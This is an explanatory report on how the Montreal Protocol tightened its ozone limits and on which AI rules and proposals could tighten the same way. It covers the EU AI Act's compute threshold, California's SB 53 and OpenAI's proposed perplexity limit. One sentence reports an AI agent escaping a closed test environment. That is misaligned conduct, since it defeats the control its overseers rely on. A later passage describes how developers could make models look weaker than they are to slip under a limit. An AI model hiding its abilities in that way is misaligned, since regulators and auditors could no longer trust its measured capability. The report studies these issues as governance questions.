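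The trade measures become more powerful as more countries join. A refrigerator maker in a non-member country loses a few customers when the treaty has 20 members and nearly all its foreign customers when the treaty has 150. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models joining as a game in which each government's choice depends on what the others do. Each new member gives the remaining countries less reason to join if they can benefit from other countries' cuts without joining, but more reason if they lose trade by staying out. Dugoua cites this work as evidence that the trade measures encouraged full participation.

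*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries opening up their trade ratified the treaty's amendments faster. This fits the explanation, although governments that favour open trade may be more willing to sign treaties in general.

Trade measures put less pressure on a country with a large home market and its own factories. The Stimson Center credits the Multilateral Fund with attracting China, and the fund's promise to pay the extra costs of conversion probably mattered as much there as the threat to exports.

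Countries that miss a limit go through a procedure that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in 1992. Each country reports its own production and trade every year, and one that expects to miss a limit can report itself and ask for help. The Implementation Committee examines the case and recommends what the Meeting of the Parties should do. The parties usually name the country, express concern and help it get back on schedule. Late and unverified data have been a recurring problem, although the agencies that carry out the Multilateral Fund's projects can confirm some of the figures.

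The parties can also suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled chemicals with other members. They first suspended trade in November 2025, against North Korea. For more than thirty years before that, countries mostly complied without this harshest penalty. They had their own reasons to comply, including money from the fund and the falling price of substitutes.

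### What the tightening depended on

DeSombre (2000) called the ozone experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular", and doubted that it could serve as a general model. The treaty's history supports some of this doubt. Methyl bromide came under the same panels and adjustment procedure as CFCs, but its phase-out was delayed much longer. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* attributes the difference to economics, because the treaty was a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and methyl bromide offered no comparable opportunity. The design was therefore not enough by itself. The years before 1987 suggest that favourable circumstances were not enough either, because research had stopped even though the companies and the chemistry were already in place.

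The case that the treaty's design made a difference is strongest for the binding first deadline and the technology panel. The separate effect of the adjustment procedure is harder to establish, because the parties could not use it to add new chemicals and industry was ahead of the legal limits for much of this time. Adjustments probably mattered most for countries that would have been slow to ratify, and they reassured companies that slow ratification abroad would not leave competitors free to sell CFCs.

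The table lists the conditions that seem to have mattered and marks whether a treaty can create them or has to find them.

| Condition | Create or find? | In the ozone case |
|---|---|---|
| A binding first limit with a date | Create | The 50 per cent cut of 1987 restarted research on substitutes |
| Regular reviews and a way to change limits for everyone | Create | The 1990 review led to the first end date for CFCs, and the 1992 review to an earlier one |
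| A procedure for members that miss a limit | Create | Mostly help and publicity, with suspension in reserve |
| Industry experts who give honest advice | Partly create | Users joined the panel because they expected stricter limits |
| Trade penalties for outsiders | Partly create | They worked because most of the market was inside the treaty |
| Money for poorer countries | Partly create | Donors had to be willing to pay |
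| An agreed measure of the harm | Partly create | The panels could calculate chlorine, but the chemistry had to allow it |
| Substitutes within technical reach | Find, though a deadline can speed up their development | Known molecules and non-chemical methods covered most uses |
| A few producers able to profit from the change | Find | About 15 manufacturers, some with strong research laboratories |
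| Benefits far above costs for a leading country | Find | The United States gained even from acting alone |

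## Where has the procedure been slow or failed to act?

A treaty like the Montreal Protocol can fail because nobody notices a problem, the experts don't study it, governments don't agree to act, or countries break the limits they have accepted. The Protocol has had trouble with all four, but most of its long delays happened because governments didn't agree to act. They usually had the evidence and still left a chemical exempt or off the list of controlled substances.

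### Methyl bromide after its phase-out date

Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide on their fields in 2005, apart from "critical uses". But the American exemption for that year included 7,659 tonnes of new production and imports, about the same as the country's limit in 2003 and 2004. That earlier limit was 30 per cent of a base level of about 25,500 tonnes, or roughly 7,650 tonnes.

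The exemptions then shrank. Total American critical use, including old stocks, fell by an average of 28 per cent a year, from the 8,942 tonnes allowed in March 2004 to about 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year the country had an exemption. Australia still had an exemption of about 29 tonnes a year around 2020, to treat soil for young strawberry plants.

The methyl bromide committee examined each request for an exemption, and the parties approved the amounts openly, but the test they had agreed on for critical uses was too lenient. The exemptions probably also slowed the search for alternatives. Engineers worked hard to replace CFCs because they expected to lose them, but a strawberry grower who expected another exemption had less reason to try alternatives.

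The treaty sets no limit on a larger use of methyl bromide, the quarantine and pre-shipment treatments in which exporters and port authorities fumigate timber, grain and other cargo to kill pests. These treatments use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee told delegates in July 2026 that countries had phased out 62,000 tonnes of other uses, but that the amount in the air had stopped falling because of the exempt ones. Methyl bromide stays in the air for less than a year, so its concentration follows emissions closely.

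The committee considers that effective, safer alternatives to methyl bromide are available, with more options for pre-shipment treatment than for quarantine. New Zealand and China have cut their use of methyl bromide for these purposes sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs considerably. New Zealand cut its use through national emission rules, which suggests that other countries could too. The parties could also limit these uses of methyl bromide in all countries, but they have not agreed to do so.

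### Twenty-six years to limit HFCs

In 1989 the technology panel expected HFCs to replace about a tenth of CFC use, and the Multilateral Fund later helped pay for factories to switch to them. The UN climate panel published estimates of HFCs' warming effect in its first report, in 1990, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016.

Switching to HFCs was reasonable in itself. HFC-134a does not destroy ozone, and by the warming potentials listed in the treaty, a tonne of it warms the climate about an eighth as much as a tonne of the CFC-12 it often replaced. But demand for cooling kept growing, and nothing in the treaty prevented HFC use from growing with it.

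The parties needed an amendment to limit HFCs, and it was unclear which treaty should cover them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 included HFCs, but counted them together with carbon dioxide and other gases and set no limits for developing countries. In 2009, Mauritius and Micronesia proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. China, India and several other countries objected that a treaty on ozone should not control gases that do not deplete it.

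This objection had some legal merit, but it delayed action while HFC consumption grew. If consumption grew by 10 per cent a year, the low end of the growth rate for 2016, it almost doubled during the seven years of negotiation. Detection and assessment had worked, since scientists were measuring HFCs in the air and could calculate their effect.

Ratification has added delay. The Kigali Amendment had 169 ratifications in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and 176 a year later, according to allAfrica. At that rate, the remaining 22 parties would need about three more years. Countries that join late also miss the first steps of the schedule. The amendment took effect for Azerbaijan only in 2026, and in July its delegates were still asking the other parties how to set its baseline and which cuts applied to it and when.

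### Illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 is the clearest failure of enforcement. By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all new production worldwide, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked about 54,000 tonnes of the gas a year between 2002 and 2012. Emissions should have declined slowly as this stock ran down.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had instead risen to about 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016. They inferred this from atmospheric measurements. The atmosphere contained about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, of which roughly 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, broke down each year. With emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year, the total should have fallen by about 46,000 tonnes a year. It was falling more slowly, so emissions had to be higher. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and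 southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and samples from Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheap and worked well. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

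| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | About 2013 | |
| Researchers publish the increase | May 2018 | About five years |
| The parties ask their panels to investigate | November 2018 | Six months |
| Researchers trace much of it to eastern China | May 2019 | Six months |
| Researchers publish a return to earlier levels | February 2021 | 21 months |

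Chinese authorities began inspecting foam makers and closing illegal plants in 2018. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017. They thought a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery had been avoided, perhaps because of the early publications and the response in China.

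Detecting the increase in emissions took much longer than correcting it, because the increase had to continue for several years before researchers could distinguish it from natural changes in the winds that carry CFCs into the stratosphere. If extra emissions averaged 13,000 tonnes a year for six years, they totalled 78,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter of the world's CFC-11 emissions in a single year around 1990. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the illegal production also left an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in buildings and products. Foam releases this gas slowly, so emissions continue after governments stop the factories.

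The treaty's own reporting system did not help, because an illegal plant does not appear in the figures that its government reports.

### HFC-23: a known gap with no known cause

HFC-23, one of the strongest greenhouse gases the treaty controls, is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy the HFC-23 from their plants as far as practicable. But there is little demand for the gas, and releasing it is cheaper for plant operators than burning it.

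Estimates of HFC-23 emissions based on atmospheric measurements are also higher than those based on government reports. In 2020, Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported that emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, although the reductions that China and India had announced implied a steep fall. The technology panel now estimates emissions from what governments report, using data up to 2023 for its 2025 update, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The science panel estimates them from the amount in the atmosphere. In November 2025, the two panels put the gap between their results at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. The treaty gives HFC-23 a warming potential 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

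The two sets of figures began to diverge widely in 2015. The technology panel has found no new industry that could explain the gap. It noted that the market for carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 also ended in 2015, but called any link speculative. Operators may have stopped burning the gas when they were no longer paid to do so, but nobody has shown that this happened.

One delegation wanted to ask the panels for more detail about emissions from eastern China, where a discrepancy had also appeared around 2015. Others strongly opposed naming a region, and the parties removed the reference. They asked for another analysis and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain their methods voluntarily. A year later the discrepancy remained, and the parties encouraged countries to share emission estimates based on air measurements, again voluntarily, and asked the science panel for more work,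 as the Ozone Secretariat reported.

In its account of the 2025 meeting, EIA argues that the high emissions raise concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment. That seems right, but the parties cannot bring a compliance case until they establish which country the gas came from, and in 2025 they removed wording that would have requested information about the most obvious possible source. The emissions were detected, but the parties' reluctance to let the panels identify who is responsible has since delayed action and makes enforcement almost impossible.

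### The feedstock exemption

The treaty does not count a chemical as "production" if a factory uses all of it to make something else. Negotiators reasoned that a chemical used up in this way, called a feedstock, never reaches the air, but a small share escapes from pipes, tanks and reactors. When the quantities are large, a small error in the assumed leak rate makes a large difference to estimated emissions. A plant that handles 100,000 tonnes a year emits 500 tonnes if it loses 0.5 per cent and 3,000 tonnes if it loses 3 per cent.

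The quantities used as feedstock have been growing. The panel's committee on medical uses and chemicals told delegates in July 2026 that the growth since 2020 has mainly involved HCFCs such as HCFC-22, which have fairly low ozone-depleting potentials. The committee attributed the recent growth in feedstock emissions to demand for tetrafluoroethylene and hexafluoropropylene, which manufacturers use to make non-stick coatings and other fluorinated plastics. The phase-out of HCFCs will not stop their production as feedstock. Making HCFC-22 also creates HFC-23, so the exemption adds to that problem too.

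At the November 2025 meeting, several countries proposed a decision to collect better information on feedstocks. Supporters pointed to new findings that feedstock emissions were much higher than previously assumed, and stressed that reporting would be voluntary. Opponents objected to the extra work, questioned whether feedstocks were responsible for the increase, and argued that some of the data belonged under the climate convention. One delegate asked what purpose the proposal served, since the treaty exempted feedstocks.

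The negotiators dropped an invitation to report emissions from individual processes. They provisionally agreed to ask the technology panel for an update in 2027, but did not agree to ask how feedstock emissions could affect the ozone layer in future. They also could not agree to mention halon-1301, which some factories make as a raw material for the insecticide fipronil. Those who wanted to mention it offered vaguer wording about processes with "exceptionally high" leak rates, but the negotiators did not agree to that either. The group ended without a decision.

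Some opponents thought a decision was unnecessary because the panels were already studying feedstocks. The panels can do this without a decision, and the technology panel plans to publish new estimates in its next report. But the failure to agree led to a weaker assessment, because the panels had told the parties that they would welcome more guidance, and they can hardly calculate leak rates for factories that provide no data.

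### How governments kept nitrous oxide off the panels' list of tasks

The Montreal Protocol does not control nitrous oxide, part of which turns into ozone-destroying nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere. The gas occurs naturally but also comes from fertilised soil, manure and some chemical plants. In 2009, A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues estimated its ozone-depleting potential at 0.017, meaning that a tonne of it destroys 1.7% as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. Human activity releases about 10 million tonnes a year. That is equivalent to 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11, more than three times the CFC-11 emissions of 2019.

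In July 2026, Lesotho proposed asking the science and technology panels for information on the gas, which it described as the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance. It then withdrew the proposal, saying that African countries needed to discuss it further among themselves. Lesotho said it was asking for an assessment, not limits, and hoped to bring the request back at a later meeting.

Other countries still objected. Bahrain, with support from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and several others, argued that developing countries were already busy with existing obligations, that their farmers depended on nitrous oxide sources, and that other treaties were better suited to the subject. Russia denied any connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, contrary to decades of research. It also thought a European air pollution treaty already covered nitrous oxide, but that treaty's 1988 protocol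 limits nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, which are different gases. Switzerland, the European Union, Britain and South Africa welcomed future discussion. The parties closed the agenda item for the time being.

The science panel has discussed nitrous oxide in its regular public assessments, so governments have not hidden the science. But the parties can withhold a formal request for the next stage of work, such as a technology panel study of which emissions countries could cut and at what cost. In 1989 delegates could debate an end to CFCs because they had such estimates for each use. A country that expects to dislike a limit can object before the estimates exist, when there is less evidence to debate.

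Bahrain's concern about farming deserves some weight, though. Most man-made nitrous oxide comes from microbes in farm soil, where a limit on production and consumption would not work. Such a limit could work for chemical plants, where operators can destroy the gas before it is released. Switzerland suggested that industrial sources could fall within the treaty's scope, and it would be sensible to assess how much limiting them would achieve.

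### The 2026 funding decision

In November 2026 the parties gave the Multilateral Fund little more than half of the technology panel's lowest estimate for 2027–2029. The panel's first estimate, from May, was really a set of estimates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) breaks it down in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
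| Cutting HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| Supporting national ozone offices and other standing costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

The lowest and highest totals differ by $473 million. About $270 million of the gap comes from the timing of payments for HFC projects, since the high estimate assumes larger payments at the start. Another $122 million comes from using the fund's official cost guidelines for HCFC projects instead of what past projects had cost. Most of the remaining $80 million or so depends on whether the estimate allows for small and medium-sized companies. So a donor could have preferred the low end without disputing what countries had to do.

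In the supplementary report, the recalculation that governments requested in July lowered both ends of the range by only about 4 per cent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* lists their requests, including versions based on historical costs and on each country's costs over the past six years. allAfrica reported that the new figures included support costs. If the May figures did not, the real reduction was somewhat larger.

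Three years earlier, the parties had come much closer to funding what their experts said was needed. The panel estimated that 2024–2026 would require at least $1 billion, according to the *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an American campaign group, and the parties agreed on $965 million. About half of that was left over from the previous round, so new contributions have since fallen by roughly a quarter, to $360 million.

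It is unclear whether the parties failed to act on the assessment. The $335 million carried over into the new round equals more than a third of the previous round's total, so in the short term many countries seem to be limited by how fast they can prepare and carry out projects. American delegates predicted something like this in 2025, when they argued that the fund was unlikely to approve spending much more than half of its money. If they were right, paying even the panel's lowest estimate in full could have left another large surplus.

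If projects speed up later, the fund may no longer have the money for them. The panel estimates that 2030–2032 will require a further $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, and work that slips from this round would add to that. Developing countries must also finish most of their HCFC phase-out by 2030. Under the terms agreed in London in 1990, a country that misses a limit can argue that it received too little help, and a smaller fund would make that argument more convincing.

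### Does outside measurement make up for these faults?

The treaty's defenders can fairly reply that the world knows about many of these problems because independent scientists were measuring the air. They can also point to CFC-11, where publication led to inspections and emissions fell within about a year. The overall record supports them too. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent, and 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for the previous year by the end of October 2025. According to an Earth Negotiations Bulletin analysis quoted by IISD, the Protocol is widely regarded as "the most effective environmental treaty in history".

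Measurement helps most where a country is breaking a limit it has already accepted. China's government had promised to end CFC-11 production, so it had no reason to defend the illegal plants once their emissions became public. Measurement does much less to reduce legal emissions. The parties already know that quarantine treatments keep methyl bromide in the air, and more precise readings will not make them end the exemption for those treatments.

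Locating a source also depends on having a monitoring station in the right place. Researchers could trace CFC-11 emissions to eastern China because South Korea and Japan had instruments downwind. A plant releasing the gas in much of Africa, South America or southern Asia could operate for longer before anyone located it. Global averages would eventually show the extra gas, but not which country it came from.

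The parties have been trying to fill these gaps. Scientific advisers identified ten suitable locations for stations in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam expressed interest in hosting stations, and China is building a large one. The sums are small compared with the Multilateral Fund. The parties allowed up to $100,000 in 2026 for work on the sites, and the European Union was trying to secure €4.5 million to set up at least three more stations.

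Money was only part of the difficulty with monitoring stations. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations were voluntary and must not be used to police countries. Iran asked whether neighbours whose air a station could measure would also have to consent, which might give a country emitting a banned gas a say over the station that could detect it. Delegates also had to settle who would own the data and who would be liable if something went wrong. When Canada, the European Union and others proposed publishing a list each September of countries that had not reported their data, India objected that naming them could seem punitive.

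The November meeting in Kigali did not resolve these disputes. But in June, the fund's executive committee had already created a budget for pilot projects, so some stations may still go ahead without a decision by all the parties.

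## Which AI rules and proposals can be tightened in a similar way?

Governments could keep tightening the ozone limits because the treaty set up standing expert panels, let members change limits without ratification, and made the limits binding on every member. Most AI arrangements have only one or two of these features. The European Union's AI Act has a version of all three, but it puts safety duties on the developers of powerful models and does not limit how powerful a model can be. In late 2026, the companies that build these models began discussing such limits among themselves.

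### Two assessments that nobody has to act on

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies. In 1989, by contrast, American officials co-chaired ozone panels.

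The panel's main task is to write a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses. The summary should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The first was due in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference in Geneva, about five months after the panel's members were appointed. The ozone panels normally get a year for their reports. The conference is a forum for discussion and cannot set limits for anyone.

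The International AI Safety Report is older. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report. The ozone treaty's technology panel also publishes progress reports between its full assessments, but those assessments are four years apart and the progress reports are annual.

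No rule-making body has to respond to either assessment. The parties to the Montreal Protocol do not have to follow their panels' advice, but their regular reviews require them to consider it at a meeting where they can also change the limits.

People who hold up the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI do not always mean the link between its scientific assessments and its adjustment procedure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) names the ozone treaty's science panel, along with the UN climate panel, as a possible model for an expert commission on advanced AI, but it does not borrow the adjustment procedure. The Stimson Center's article on lessons for cyberspace draws instead on the way industry came to accept controls.

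### The European Union's adjustable threshold

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold.

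Engineers often estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of word pieces in the training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion word pieces takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold.

Under Article 51, the European Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by *delegated act*, a legal measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the national governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can extend this period to six months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The new threshold then applies throughout the Union without a vote in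 any national parliament.

This is the closest existing equivalent to an ozone adjustment, and it takes effect about as fast, but the Commission has reasons to move the threshold in either direction. The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, the Commission has a reason to raise the threshold and release older models from the duties. The ozone parties never had to consider whether to raise a CFC limit because other chemicals had become worse. The Commission also has a reason to lower the threshold if companies learn to build equally capable models with less computation. For example, if a model took 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations and better methods could match it with a third of that, the new model would take 9 × 10²⁴ and escape the presumption.

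The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. They can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class despite being below the threshold. The Commission may then investigate or classify the model, but the Act doesn't require it to. Still, the experts can name a particular company's model, whereas the ozone parties would not even allow a mention of eastern China in their panels' next task.

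The Commission must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, the same interval as in the ozone treaty. But legislators can loosen the Act at any time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. It proposed a delay to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal would not change the compute threshold. Such delays have to go through the ordinary legislative process, which is slow by EU standards but much easier than persuading nearly 200 governments to relax an ozone limit.

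### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times as high. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation.

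The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them, by passing a new law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have had a state agency update its threshold by regulation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The first review already has reason to correct California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for a "frontier model". In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer calculations than that to train. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, these included some models that advanced the frontier, and many were far below the threshold. On these figures, several of the world's most capable models fell outside the law's definition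 less than a year after it took effect.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned of a related problem. The paper argued that governments had written their rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In *pretraining*, the first main stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. SB 53 also counts the computation used in the second main stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and the training rewards good results. But no training threshold counts the computation a model uses while answering.

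### Draft treaties

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare, Dimowo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that countries first agree on a general treaty with broad aims, including sharing AI's benefits and managing its global risks, and then negotiate protocols under it on particular problems. The ozone agreements have the same structure, with the Montreal Protocol of 1987 under the Vienna Convention of 1985.

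Governments did all the tightening under the Montreal Protocol, because the Vienna Convention set no limits to adjust. An AI framework convention could bring governments together regularly, but each new protocol would need ratification. Unless a protocol included an adjustment clause, countries would have to negotiate and ratify new rules each time the technology changed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for AI training runs that a technical body could revise as methods improved. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Under the proposal, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above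 10²², and track AI chips to check compliance.

These would be real limits, stricter than any in force, since the ban would start at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. The draft also gives experts more authority than the ozone treaty does, because the ozone panels only advise and governments make the adjustments. Letting experts move quickly makes technical sense if a better training method can suddenly make a threshold useless. But the consequences of ratifying the draft would be much harder for a parliament to predict. The worst case under the ozone treaty was a complete ban on eight chemicals, whereas a compute threshold that the technical body kept lowering would eventually cover ordinary academic research.

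### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

The latest proposal came from OpenAI. In an essay of 6 September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for coordinated limits on AI development when safety work could not keep pace, as Mink reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested a measure for these limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a general proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*.

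The proposal's first principle is that limits should be set on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that they should evolve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which stricter requirements begin. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they want every leading company to make the same commitment.

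OpenAI expects its proposed limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The ozone limits were meant to tighten until they reached zero. In both designs, though, the cautious outcome is the default. An ozone cut takes effect unless the parties agree to stop it, and OpenAI's limit would stay where it was until someone showed that going further was safe.

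Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed all this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is unfair to the principle, because a limit that rises only when safeguards pass a test could hold for years if the safeguards were bad. But it is a fair description of the proposal as published. Constantin noted that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman set no test for that. The ozone negotiators of 1987 did not know how large a cut was needed either, but they still specified a 50 per cent cut and a date.

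Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. They cite OpenAI's pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. They describe the competitive disadvantage as real. The European Community used much the same argument in 1987 to defend a smaller cut in CFCs. For now, OpenAI's proposal relies on companies to adopt the limits voluntarily. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Altman hopes discussion of the measure will contribute to the safety standards that companies promised to develop under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the American government.

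### What perplexity measures

Pachocki's measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each word piece in a test document, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers then look at the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually followed:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Here *N* is the number of word pieces in the document and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct piece. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were picking at random from four options each time. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on it is a floor that developers agree not to go below.

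The measure has two advantages. Ordinary tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observed that pretraining loss has held up well while many such tests became obsolete. Pretraining loss also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that perplexity was much better than computation alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

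Perplexity resembles the chlorine figures that the ozone panels used to compare policies in 1989. But the panels also had a target, the chlorine level at which the Antarctic hole had appeared, and perplexity has no such reference point. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki similarly concedes that one weakness of the measure is its detachment from practical tests of what a model can do.

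Comparing companies is also hard, because each one splits text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same sentence a total probability of one in 16. If one model treats the sentence as a single piece, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two pieces, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a common scale by testing every company's models on the same data. The ozone treaty also offers a precedent for managing without a common scale, since it measured each country's cuts against that country's own 1986 level. AI rules could similarly start by tying each company's limit to its own earlier models.

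### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's models, comparing their loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

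| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. Don't Worry About the Vase pointed out that, on OpenAI's published curve, pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have had almost no effect during those years. It would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

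In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at the same perplexity would still gain about 5. A limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' private models. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

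The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to every word piece containing that letter, but it could still be very capable. A company could also do this less conspicuously. For example, it could take a model with a loss of 1.0 and train it to give a probability of one in a billion to one word piece in every hundred, choosing pieces the model would otherwise have predicted almost perfectly. Each of those pieces adds about 20.7 to the total, so the average loss rises to about 1.21, but the model is as good as before on the other 99 per cent of text.

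Auditors could look for such tricks by reading a company's training code and data, or by briefly retraining a model to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the crude cases. They are less confident about honest changes, such as training models to predict several word pieces at once, where it may be unclear whether anyone is cheating.

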